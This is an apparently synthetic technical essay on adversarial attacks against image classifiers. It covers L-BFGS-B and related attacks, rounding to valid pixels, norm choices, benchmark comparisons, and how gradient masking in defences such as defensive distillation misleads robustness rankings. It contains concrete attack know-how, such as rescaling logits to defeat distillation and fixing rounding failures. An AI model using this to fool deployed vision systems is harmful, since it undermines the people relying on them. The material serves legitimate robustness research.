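An ordinary image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, while an optimiser returns values in between. Saving the image rounds these values, and the network may then give the image its original label again. An attack on image files can only use images that a file can store, so a distance measured before rounding can be below the true minimum, as can a distance measured with out-of-bounds pixels.

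Rounding matters more when the perturbation is smaller. The 2013 distortion of 0.058 for the 100-100-10 digit network corresponds to about 15 brightness levels per pixel, and the AlexNet figure to about 1.7. Carlini and Wagner's average L2 distance on ImageNet is 0.32, which would be only about 0.16 of a level if spread evenly over the 268,203 values their network takes as input. Rounding would remove such a change completely.

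Bu and colleagues measured the effect of rounding with 100 ImageNet photographs and default settings. Before rounding, L-BFGS, DeepFool (which steps repeatedly towards a linear approximation of the boundary) and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack all succeeded every time. After rounding, their success rates were 77%, 23% and 10% respectively. In a test on 100 MNIST images, the success rate of Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver fell from 42% to zero.

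A perturbation that goes well past the boundary survives rounding more easily, so a high survival rate may be a sign of loose distances and doesn't show that L-BFGS is the best of these methods. Bu and colleagues warn that comparisons between the tools may be unfair because they tested the tools in different settings. They tried to make L-BFGS produce larger perturbations, but this didn't raise its success rate after rounding.

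Methods that reduce the measured distance can make rounding failures more common. Bu and colleagues tested two attacks that had lost no successes to rounding. When they turned on Foolbox's bisection between the original and adversarial images, both attacks lost 90% of their successes to rounding. Bisection is still useful for measuring the unrounded distance, but a distance for image files needs a further check after rounding.

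When rounding undoes an attack, Carlini and Wagner change one pixel at a time to another permitted value, and they report that this never failed for their attacks. Attacks can also require the target's logit to exceed all others by a margin before rounding. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) required a margin of 0.15 for the L-BFGS-B baseline in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. Rounding errors still affected 8.3% of the adversarial examples the baseline found on the MNIST training set. They didn't use a larger margin because the baseline then found significantly fewer examples. For their own method, they used a margin of 3.0 when generating training examples, which they say eliminated the problem.

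In the two-pixel example, requiring a margin can make an attack fail even though a valid adversarial example exists. Suppose the target's logit minus the source's is 2r₁ + r₂ − 1. The pixels can rise by at most 0.1 and 0.9, so the largest possible margin is 0.1, and an attack that requires 0.15 finds nothing.

### The choice of norm

L-BFGS-B minimises a smooth objective while keeping each variable within its own limits. The squared L2 norm suits it, but the L∞ norm doesn't, because its gradient involves only the pixel with the largest change. Carlini and Wagner give the example of two pixels, one changed by 0.5 and the other by slightly less. The norm penalises only the larger change, so one step may reduce it and increase the other, and the next may do the reverse. They found that gradient descent on this objective gave very poor results, so they replaced the norm with a penalty on the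 part of each change above a threshold. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time all the changes are below it.

L-BFGS-B can enforce an L∞ limit of ε on the perturbation directly, because the limit is a set of simple bounds. The solver minimises the loss alone while keeping each perturbed pixel between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(1, xᵢ + ε). An outer search looks for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds, so the attack needs no penalty constant. In the two-pixel example, the attack fails at ε = 0.5, where 2r₁ + r₂ can reach only 0.7, and first succeeds at ε = 0.8, the true L∞ minimum.

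Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used the same kind of outer search to turn fixed-radius attacks into minimum-distance ones. Two versions of APGD run this way ranked first and second among the L∞ attacks they tested on CIFAR-10. These results don't cover L-BFGS-B, but they show that searching over ε can work very well.

Later papers disagree about which norm the 2013 attack minimised. Szegedy and colleagues state the original problem with the L2 norm, then write only |r| in the penalised version. Carlini and Wagner read this as squared L2, as do Rauber and colleagues. Bastani and colleagues read it as L∞, as do Cinà and colleagues in their table of attacks. L2 is the more likely reading because it matches the stated problem and the distortion the 2013 paper reports.

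If the attack did minimise L∞, the published distortions would still be upper bounds on the minimum L2 distortion, but looser ones. For a linear boundary with normally distributed weights and no pixels at their limits, the smallest L∞ perturbation has an L2 norm about 25% above the L2 minimum.

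## What L-BFGS-B misses when compared with other methods

The Reluplex study didn't test L-BFGS-B, so the evidence on L-BFGS-B's errors comes from comparisons with other attacks. If another attack finds a closer valid example for the same image, the L-BFGS-B distance was too high by at least the difference between the two distances. If it finds nothing closer, we learn little, because both attacks may have missed the nearest example.

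### A linear program on the same digits

Bastani and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the 10,000 MNIST test images using both Tabacof and Valle's L-BFGS-B tool and a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Both attacks targeted the runner-up label, and each took about 1.5 seconds per image.

An attack succeeded if it changed an image's label without changing any pixel by more than 20 of the 255 brightness levels. L-BFGS-B succeeded on 1.32% of the images (about 132), and the linear program succeeded on 7.15% (about 715). If all the linear program's examples are valid, L-BFGS-B missed more than four-fifths of the images on which an attack could have succeeded.

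The linear program uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear wherever none of its units switches on or off. It works as follows:

1. Run the original image through the network and record which ReLU units are on.
2. Require every unit to stay in the same state. Each logit is then a linear function of the pixels.
3. Require the target's logit to be at least as high as all the others.
4. Find the smallest ε for which some image meets these conditions with no pixel changed by more than ε.

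Solving the whole program at once took more than two minutes per image. Bastani and colleagues cut this to 1.5 seconds by starting with just the equations and adding an inequality only when the current solution violated it.

The linear program's answer is exact for one linear region and one target label, so it is still only an upper bound on d*. In the one-ReLU network from the discussion of local minima, the unit is off at the original image, so the program must stay above r = −0.2. It returns a distance of 3 and misses the adversarial example at r = −1, just as descent does. If the region contains no adversarial example, the program returns nothing.

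Bastani and colleagues also tried the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. With a change of 20 levels, it fooled LeNet on one of 10,000 test images, so L-BFGS-B did far better. The fast gradient sign method would be optimal in L∞ for a network with two classes and a linear boundary, so its near-total failure suggests that LeNet is far from linear over 20 levels. The linear program therefore probably searches only a small part of the permitted range, and the true share of vulnerable images may be well above 7.15%.

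They then continued training LeNet on adversarial examples from each attack and measured the resulting networks with both.

| Network | Accuracy | L-BFGS-B succeeds | Linear program succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Trained on L-BFGS-B examples, two rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Trained on linear-program examples, two rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

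Training on L-BFGS-B examples reduced the number of vulnerable images by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS-B, but by less than 3% when measured with the linear program. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the examples that L-BFGS-B finds.

### Other differences between the two attacks

The two attacks may not have minimised the same norm. Bastani and colleagues measured success in L∞, but Tabacof and Valle don't state which norm their tool minimises.

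The perturbations that Tabacof and Valle describe look more like those of an L2 attack than an L∞ attack. On ImageNet photographs, their excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, averaged 6.5, compared with 0 for a normal distribution. An ideal L∞ attack moves nearly every pixel up or down by the same amount, which gives a value close to −2. An L2 attack on a linear boundary changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so a few pixels can change much more than the rest. The high kurtosis isn't conclusive, because a badly optimised L∞ objective could also produce heavy tails.

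A mismatch of norms could explain the whole gap. For a linear boundary with 784 normally distributed weights, ignoring the pixel bounds, the largest weight magnitude is typically about 3.4 standard deviations and the average is about 0.8. The L2-minimal perturbation therefore has an L∞ norm about 3.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.7 times the L∞ minimum. An L2 attack would stay within 20 levels only if the L∞ minimum were below about 7.4 levels.

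We can estimate how many images meet that condition by assuming that the number with a linear-program distance below t grows as a power of t. The linear program's successful examples had an average distance of 12.4 levels, which implies an exponent of about 1.63. The share of these examples below 7.4 levels is then (7.4/20)^1.63 ≈ 0.20. A fifth of 7.15% is about 1.4%, close to the 1.32% that the L-BFGS-B tool found. The match is partly luck, since real boundaries aren't linear and the power law is an assumption. Still, a perfect L2 optimiser might have done no better than the tool in this test.

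The pixel bounds may also have differed. L-BFGS-B enforces them, but Bastani and colleagues don't list them among the linear program's constraints, although their definition of the input space may imply them. This could matter a lot on MNIST, because about four in five pixels are black and can't get darker. If half of those black pixels could help the attack only by darkening, the attack can use only 60% of all pixels. If all pixels are also equally influential, the bounds raise the L∞ minimum by a factor of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. A linear program without bounds would therefore count some images as vulnerable when they are not.

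A smaller concern is that the two methods used different logit margins when generating training examples, 0.15 for L-BFGS-B and 3.0 for the linear program. It is unclear whether these margins also applied to the measurements. If the boundary is linear and the logits start 10 apart, a margin of 0.15 lengthens the perturbation by 1.5% and a margin of 3.0 by 30%. If both margins applied, they put the linear program at a disadvantage, so they can't explain why it did better.

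The average distances don't show which attack finds smaller perturbations on the same image either, because the two averages cover different images. L-BFGS-B's successful examples averaged 11.9 levels, and the linear program's averaged 12.4. An attack that succeeds only on the easiest images can have a lower average even if it finds a larger perturbation than the other attack on every one of those images.

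The LeNet experiment is therefore good evidence that this tool overestimated the minimum L∞ distances, but weak evidence that L-BFGS-B optimised its own objective badly. The same doubt applies to the training result. If the tool minimised L2, the network may have learned to resist small L2 changes, which would give it little protection against small L∞ changes.

### DeepFool's distances and times

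An L2 comparison avoids mismatched norms. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compared their attack with the 2013 method and fast gradient sign. At each step, DeepFool treats every logit as linear, estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class, and moves to the nearest estimated boundary. It repeats this until the label changes, then lengthens the perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. It uses no penalty constant or outer search.

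The distances below are averages of the perturbation's L2 norm divided by the image's L2 norm. The times are for one image on a laptop without GPU acceleration.

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool time | L-BFGS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.11 s | over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.05 s | over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 | 1.1 s | over 50 s |
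| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 | 0.22 s | over 7 s |

On four networks, L-BFGS distances were 25%, 9%, 4% and 30% higher than DeepFool's. Rounding in the published figures could account for nearly all of the 9% and 4% gaps. L-BFGS also took at least 30 times as long on all four networks, and the paper gives no L-BFGS results for its two ImageNet networks.

Fast gradient sign produced perturbations three to five times as large as those from L-BFGS. However, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single fast gradient sign step size for each dataset, chosen so that 90% of the images changed label. Most images needed a smaller step, so tuning the step for each image would have narrowed the gap.

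The comparison with DeepFool may also be unfair to L-BFGS. DeepFool's problem statement and algorithm include no pixel bounds, so its perturbed images can contain values below black or above white. On MNIST, if all pixels are equally influential and the bounds block useful changes to 40% of them, the L2 minimum rises by a factor of 1/√0.6 ≈ 1.29. That increase is larger than the 25% gap on the MNIST version of LeNet, so L-BFGS may have been as close to d* there as DeepFool was to the smaller minimum without bounds. Pixel bounds are a poor explanation for the 30% gap on CIFAR-10, where far fewer pixels start at their limits.

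The choice of target label can't have increased the distances L-BFGS found by much in the DeepFool experiment, where L-BFGS came within 4% of an untargeted attack on one CIFAR-10 network. In Carlini and Wagner's measurements, a random target nearly doubled the average distance on CIFAR-10, so the DeepFool experiment probably used nearby targets or an untargeted version of L-BFGS.

DeepFool itself overestimates the minimum distance. Carlini and Wagner reimplemented it and compared it with their own L2 attack aimed at the easiest target class. DeepFool's average distance was 2.11 against 1.36 on MNIST, 0.85 against 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 against 0.32 on ImageNet. If L-BFGS distances are 25% larger than DeepFool's, as in the DeepFool paper, they would be about 1.9 times the Carlini–Wagner distance for a convolutional network on MNIST and more than five times on CIFAR-10. These are rough guesses,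 since the two papers used different networks and implementations of DeepFool.

### The same optimiser with another loss

Carlini and Wagner give no L-BFGS distances in their tables, but they say that DeepFool finds closer examples than L-BFGS, which agrees with the DeepFool paper. Their most informative result about L-BFGS comes from defensively distilled networks, because there they changed the loss but kept the optimiser.

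Distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, here 100, and removes the division when the network is used. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. With logits this large, the single-precision rounding described earlier usually reduces the gradient to zero, so L-BFGS with the 2013 loss stops without making progress.

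When Carlini and Wagner switched L-BFGS to their logit-based loss, it no longer failed. They note that dividing the logits by 100 again before computing the original loss would also work. They give no distances for the repaired attack, but their own L2 attack fooled the distilled MNIST network at an average distance of 1.7 for the easiest target, compared with 1.36 for the ordinary network. The distilled network was therefore only slightly harder to fool, and L-BFGS had failed because of the loss and its arithmetic.

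### A large benchmark without the 2013 attack

In AttackBench, a modern benchmark, Cinà and colleagues compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They left out the 2013 L-BFGS-B attack because too few software libraries include it.

AttackBench allows every attack up to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the logits, and backward passes, which compute gradients. A wrapper around the network records the closest adversarial example that the attack tries, even if the attack's own code returns a worse one. All attacks run untargeted, nearly always with their default settings.

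The optimality score starts from a plot of the network's accuracy against the permitted size of perturbation. Its definition uses areas under such curves, but it reduces to a formula with average distances:

score = (ε₀ − d_attack) / (ε₀ − d_best).

Here d_attack is the attack's average distance over the images that the network classifies correctly, and d_best is the average of the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. The largest of those smallest distances is ε₀. Failed attacks and distances above ε₀ count as ε₀.

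An attack can score 90% even when its distances are much more than 10% above the best. If ε₀ is 1.0 and d_best is 0.2, a score of 90% corresponds to an average distance of 0.28, which is 40% above the best. The score also depends on the most robust image in the set. If one unusual image raised ε₀ to 2.0 and left the averages almost unchanged, the same attack would score about 96%. Because d_best comes from attacks, an attack that scores 100% may still not have reached d*.

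These are the five leading L2 attacks on each dataset, averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 score | ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| APGD | 92.9% | 95.9% |
| APGD, several target labels | 92.2% | 98.1% |
| PDGD | 91.7% | not in the top five |
| FMN | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| BIM | not in the top five | 97.3% |

DDN (decoupling direction and norm) takes the perturbation's direction from the gradient and sets its length separately. It shortens the perturbation after a success and lengthens it after a failure, so it needs no penalty constant. Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or otherwise separate its size from the step length, and that none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size. Most of them use plain gradient descent, so an attack can score highly without estimating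 curvature.

The benchmarked attack most similar to the 2013 attack is Carlini–Wagner, which also needs a penalty constant and an outer search. Foolbox's version scored 95.8% on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, where the best attack scored 98.9%. On a network with a certified defence, it scored 58.3%, against 88.7% for the best attack, although it fooled the network on nearly every image. L-BFGS-B might also do well on undefended networks and much worse on defended ones, but the two attacks use different losses and optimisers, so Carlini–Wagner's scores can't be applied to it.

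The budget would also have been too small for Tabacof and Valle's procedure. Each L-BFGS-B iteration needs at least one forward and one backward pass, so a run of 150 iterations uses at least 300 passes, and the 21-run search described earlier would need at least 6,300. Doubling C first produces a success in the tenth run, but AttackBench would have stopped the search by the seventh and recorded a failure. Cinà and colleagues shortened the Carlini–Wagner attack's search to fit the budget, and they would need to do the same for L-BFGS-B before its score was a useful measure of tightness.

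### An attack that uses L-BFGS-B for a smaller problem

AttackBench includes one attack whose optimiser Cinà and colleagues list as L-BFGS-B, the Brendel–Bethge attack from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019). Its low score is not a measurement of the 2013 method, which uses the optimiser for a different purpose.

The 2013 attack starts at the original image and minimises an objective that contains the whole network. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that already has a different label, usually far away. It bisects the line between the two images to find the boundary, then walks along the boundary towards the original. At each point it computes one gradient, treats the boundary as flat and chooses a step δ that

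- brings the image as close as possible to the original
- keeps every pixel between 0 and 1
- lands on the flat approximation of the boundary
- is no longer than a set limit, because the approximation holds only nearby.

This subproblem doesn't involve the network. In L2, it also reduces to two unknowns, however many pixels there are. Write a for the vector from the current image to the original and b for the boundary's gradient. Attach a multiplier λ to the boundary condition and a multiplier μ ≥ 0 to the limit on length. The best change to each pixel is then

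δᵢ = (aᵢ − λbᵢ/2) / (1 + μ), clipped so that the pixel stays between 0 and 1.

Only λ and μ remain to be found. Finding them is a convex problem with a continuous gradient and a single bound, so it suits L-BFGS-B far better than a deep network's loss does.

The two-pixel image from the discussion of bounds illustrates one such step. The original is (0.9, 0.1), and the label changes once 2r₁ + r₂ reaches 1. Suppose the attack is at (1, 1), where 2r₁ + r₂ is 1.1, and the limit on step length is large enough that μ = 0. Then a = (−0.1, −0.9) and b = (2, 1), and the step must lower 2r₁ + r₂ by 0.1. With λ = −1.6, the formula gives a change of 1.5 for the first pixel and −0.1 for the second. The first change is clipped to 0 because that pixel is already white. The new image is (1, 0.9), and its perturbation of (0.1, 0.8) is the true minimum. On a curved boundary, the attack needs many such steps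 and can still end in a local minimum.

Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on six networks with 1,000 images each and extensively tuned all the competing attacks. The table gives the median L2 distances for untargeted attacks.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
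| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

On the adversarially trained MNIST network, the Carlini–Wagner distance was 2.8 times the Brendel–Bethge distance even after tuning, compared with only about 8% higher on the undefended ImageNet network. Like Carlini–Wagner, the 2013 L-BFGS-B attack starts near the original image and uses a penalty constant, so it may also overestimate the minimal perturbation most on defended networks, though Brendel and colleagues did not test it.

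In AttackBench, by contrast, Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack ranked near last in L2 on CIFAR-10, with an average success rate of 38.3% and an optimality score of 30.9%. Its results on individual networks suggest that it hardly ran. TorchAttacks' version of APGD, also in the benchmark, made one forward pass and no backward passes on each image, so its success rate should equal the share of images that the network already misclassifies. The table lists that share next to the Brendel–Bethge results.

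| CIFAR-10 network | Already misclassified | Brendel–Bethge success | Backward passes per image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.2% | 5.4% | 0 | 26.5% |
| Certified defence | 61.0% | 61.1% | 0 | 40.9% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 10.1% | 81.6% | 178 | 78.5% |
| Special activation function | 34.5% | 34.6% | 0 | 4.3% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 7.6% | 8.6% | 2 | 4.3% |

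Each step along the boundary needs a backward pass to compute a gradient. On four of the five networks, the attack made almost no backward passes and fooled almost none of the correctly classified images. It still made about 630 forward passes per image, which is consistent with repeated failure to find a starting point. It used less than a third of its budget on these networks, so the failures weren't caused by running out of budget. On the one network where it made many backward passes, it succeeded on most images.

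Initialisation is a likely cause. Brendel and colleagues mention random noise as a possible starting point, but their experiments started from the closest real image with a different label, which is nearly always available. Cinà and colleagues used the library's default settings. They report that the original implementation crashes if none of its starting images is misclassified.

Optimality scores call for caution when an attack often fails. TorchAttacks' APGD succeeded on 5.2% of images for the undefended network, all of them apparently misclassified before the attack. Its score should be close to zero by the benchmark's formula, but the published table gives 66.2%. The success rates and pass counts are therefore a better guide to how the Brendel–Bethge attack performed than its optimality score of 30.9%.

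## Using the distances to rank models and defences

Researchers often compare reported distances to decide which of two networks is harder to fool, or whether a defence works. The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The attack reports a larger distance for network B than for network A.
2. Both distances are valid.
3. Therefore B is more robust than A.

A larger reported distance doesn't show that a model is more robust, because a valid distance is only an upper bound on the true minimal distance d*. The slack is the percentage by which the reported distance exceeds d*. Suppose model A has a true distance of 1.0 and 5% slack, and model B has a true distance of 0.9 and 40% slack. The attack reports 1.05 for A and 1.26 for B, so B looks 20% more robust than A when it is actually 10% less robust.

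The missing premise is that the slack is similar for both networks. How similar it has to be depends on the size of B's lead. Since a reported distance equals d* × (1 + slack), B is more robust only if

reported B / reported A > (1 + slack B) / (1 + slack A).

In the example, the left side is 1.20 and the right side is 1.33. If we know nothing about A's slack, we have to allow for it being zero, so the ranking is safe only if B's slack is below 20%. With a fourfold lead, the ranking would be safe if B's slack were below 300%.

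Real attacks have produced such reversals. In tests by Brendel and colleagues, the Carlini–Wagner attack gave a median L2 distance of 3.24 for an adversarially trained MNIST network and 2.78 for one with a provable defence. Their own attack gave 1.15 and 1.62, reversing the order. These distances are also upper bounds, so it is still unclear which network is more robust, but there is no longer a reason to rank the adversarially trained one first.

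### Gradient masking

The true distance d* depends only on the labels a network gives, while an attack like L-BFGS-B also depends on the network's gradients. A defence can therefore increase the slack without increasing d*. For example, multiplying a network's logits by 100 changes no label, so d* stays the same for every image in every norm. But the softmax probabilities move very close to 0 or 1, and an attack that computes its loss from them may get a gradient of zero.

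Some networks learn to mask their gradients during training, and some defences mask them by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three ways a defence can do this. Non-differentiable operations or numerical instability can make gradients missing or wrong, randomness in the network or its input can make them noisy, and very deep computations can make them vanish or explode. Noise is a particular problem for L-BFGS-B because it estimates curvature by subtracting gradients and accepts steps by comparing objective values.

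AttackBench includes a CIFAR-10 network with an activation function designed to obscure gradients. Cinà and colleagues chose it knowing that gradient-free attacks can fool it. The table gives L2 optimality scores for three attacks, where 100% would mean matching the best known distance on every image.

| CIFAR-10 network | DDN | FAB | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 96.9% | 67.2% |
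| Certified defence | 88.7% | 86.1% | 57.6% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 97.9% | 97.4% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.6% | 95.6% | 50.0% |
| Special activation function | 83.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

FAB found distances close to the best known on four networks, but much larger than the best known on the fifth, which has a special activation function. Anyone ranking the five by FAB's distances would greatly overrate that network. The success rate would not reveal the problem, because FAB fooled the network on 98.2% of images and DeepFool fooled it on all of them.

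FAB and DeepFool use the gradient's size to set how far they move, while DDN uses only its direction, which may be why DDN performed better. L-BFGS-B also uses the gradient's size, so it could have the same weakness.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of gradient masking is defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed. The constant that divides the logits during training is called the temperature, T. The full procedure has four steps:

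1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

In the third step, the network can give confident answers only if its logits are still large after being divided by 100. The fourth step removes the division but leaves the logits large, which has much the same effect as multiplying an ordinary network's logits by 100.

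In the first tests on MNIST, attack success fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. These tests used a version of JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, with gradients taken through the softmax. L-BFGS and DeepFool also failed, because their gradients rounded to zero.

Carlini and Wagner got L-BFGS working again on distilled networks by changing its loss. They also suggested dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T, and this second fix shows why defensive distillation gave so little protection. The division doesn't change any predicted label, so every adversarial example for the rescaled network is also one for the distilled network, at the same distance from the original input.

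These repairs don't work for every attack. A version of JSMA that uses logits still failed because it weights a change in a very unlikely class as heavily as a change in a likely one, and distillation magnifies both. The fast gradient sign method also still failed with rescaled logits, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Their own L2 attack succeeded on every image, with these average distances:

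| Target class | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is a fair summary for MNIST, where the distances rose by 12% to 25%, but it understates the CIFAR-10 results, where they rose by 80% to 112%. The increase may be a real gain in robustness, extra slack or a difference between training runs, and we can't determine which from the distances alone. Even so, 0.36 is a very small perturbation, and the defence stopped no attacks, despite having seemed to stop 99.5% of them.

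In a second experiment, Carlini and Wagner isolated the effect of temperature by training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. They found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and the average distance to adversarial examples. The success rate of JSMA, an older attack, still fell rapidly as the temperature rose, so raising the temperature made JSMA fail without moving the adversarial examples any farther away.

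They also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, requiring the target class's logit to exceed every other logit by a large margin. Nearly all of these examples also fooled the distilled network when the margin was 40, whereas a margin of about 20 was enough between two ordinary networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which tries to improve the defence, accepts that the original masks gradients instead of reducing the model's error.

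### Deep contractive networks

L-BFGS failed outright on distilled networks, which is at least a reason for suspicion. A defence that modestly raises the L-BFGS distances is harder to judge. Gu and Rigazio (2014) reported such an increase for their deep contractive networks in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*.

Their training objective adds a penalty on how fast the network's output y changes with its input x:

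loss + λ‖∂y/∂x‖.

This derivative takes a lot of computation, so they instead penalised the derivative of each layer with respect to the one before it. They trained the networks to nearly the same accuracy as the originals and attacked both with a modified version of the 2013 method. The attack fooled the contractive networks on every image.

| MNIST network | Test error, original | Test error, contractive | Distortion, original | Distortion, contractive | Increase |
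|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 | 27% |
| 200-200-10 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 | 17% |
| Autoencoder-based | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 | 8% |
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 | 12% |

(Gu and Rigazio's formula for distortion omits the square root used in 2013, but the numbers are plausible only if they include it.)

By the rule above, if the original networks' slack could be zero, the contractive networks' slack must be below 8% to 27% for the ranking to be safe. This is hard to achieve with an L-BFGS attack, since the choice of loss alone can add 25%.

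The modification to the attack further weakens the comparison. To save computation, Gu and Rigazio used one penalty constant c for each network and dataset instead of searching for the best one for each image. They chose the constant that gave the smallest perturbations while still fooling the network more than 99% of the time. A constant low enough for the most difficult images is too low for the others, so the perturbations for those other images are larger than necessary. The size of the excess depends on how varied the images are.

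The attack can make one of two equally robust networks look more robust. Suppose networks A and B are linear, have two classes, and are each tested on two images, with all four true distances equal to 1. In network A, the gap between the logits closes at a rate of 4 per unit of distance on both images. In network B, it closes at a rate of 4 on one image and 1 on the other. With cross-entropy and the plain L2 norm, the attack succeeds only if c is at most half the rate. On network A it can use c = 2, and it returns 1.00 for both images. On network B it has to use c = 0.5, which gives 1.00 for the slow image and 1 + ln(7)/4 ≈ 1.49 for the fast one. B's average is 1.24, so it looks 24% more robust than A, a larger difference than three of the four increases in the table. The contractive penalty changes these rates, and it could make them either more or less varied.

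Such measurements can also differ between papers when the networks are undefended. Gu and Rigazio report a distortion of 0.084 for their original 100-100-10 network, while Szegedy and colleagues reported 0.058 for a network with the same layer sizes. The corresponding figures are 0.087 and 0.065 for the 200-200-10 network, and 0.098 and 0.086 for the autoencoder-based classifier. Gu and Rigazio's figures are 45%, 34% and 14% higher, and each difference is larger than the increase from the contractive penalty on the same design. Some of the difference may reflect real differences in robustness, since Gu and Rigazio's two fully connected networks used ReLU units and those of Szegedy and colleagues used sigmoid units. Gu and Rigazio's use of a single constant in the attack probably contributed too.

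There is good reason to think the penalty could work. Near an image, the distance to the boundary is roughly the logit gap divided by the size of the gap's gradient, so shrinking the gradient while keeping the gap increases d*. If training shrinks both equally, d* doesn't change. Gu and Rigazio wanted flat regions around the training images, and a wide flat region would make a network robust. But an attack that starts in the middle of a flat region has very little gradient to follow, so the slack may grow too.

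Later papers cast doubt on the gains of 8% to 27% but neither confirm nor refute them. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes contractive networks as reasonably robust to L-BFGS attacks and notes that many stronger attacks have since appeared. Carlini and Wagner list the contractive network paper among early defences that failed or brought only marginal improvements. *HAWKEYE* (2019) counts the contractive penalty among defences that hide gradients, and reports that these defences, apart from adversarial training, later failed against attackers who reconstructed the gradients with a substitute model. None of the three reports a new distance for a contractive network, and there appears to be no published re-test with a stronger attack.

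Another result in Gu and Rigazio's paper is much more reliable. They trained an autoencoder to remove adversarial perturbations and placed it in front of each classifier. It corrected at least 90% of the errors caused by existing adversarial examples, but when they attacked the combined network directly, the distortions were much smaller than for the classifier alone.

| MNIST network | Classifier alone | With autoencoder |
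|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| 200-200-10 | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder-based | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The first classifier could be the weaker of the pair only if its distortion of 0.084 were more than 71% too high. For the convolutional one, the overestimate would have to exceed 150%. The same attack thus gives fairly good evidence that the autoencoder made the networks easier to fool, but poor evidence that the contractive penalty made them harder to fool.

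### When differences in distance may be real

Slack is sometimes equal across models. The best evidence is the Reluplex study by Carlini and colleagues, which compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one of the same design. Reluplex found the true L∞ minimum for both networks in 35 of the 90 pairings of an image with a target label.

| Network | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, proved minimum | Average reduction |
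|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.042 | 0.039 | 12.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.18 | 0.165 | 11.2% |

Adversarial training made the network 4.3 times as robust as measured by the attack's distances, and the true figure is 4.2. The ranking would have been correct even if the attack's overestimates had differed much more between the two networks, because a 4.3-fold lead guarantees the right order as long as the attack overestimates the adversarially trained network's distance by less than about 330%.

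This does not necessarily hold for adversarial training in general. For the adversarially trained MNIST network that Brendel and colleagues attacked, the median L2 distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack was at least 2.8 times the true median. The two studies used different networks and norms, and either difference could explain the contrast.

The attack is most likely to overestimate the minimal distance by similar amounts for two networks that share an architecture and a training method, differ in something minor, such as the amount of training data, and have informative gradients. It should also use the same code, settings, images and target labels for both. The measured distances are less trustworthy for a defence trained on the attack's own examples, because Bastani and colleagues' LeNet became more resistant to L-BFGS-B this way but hardly improved against a linear program.

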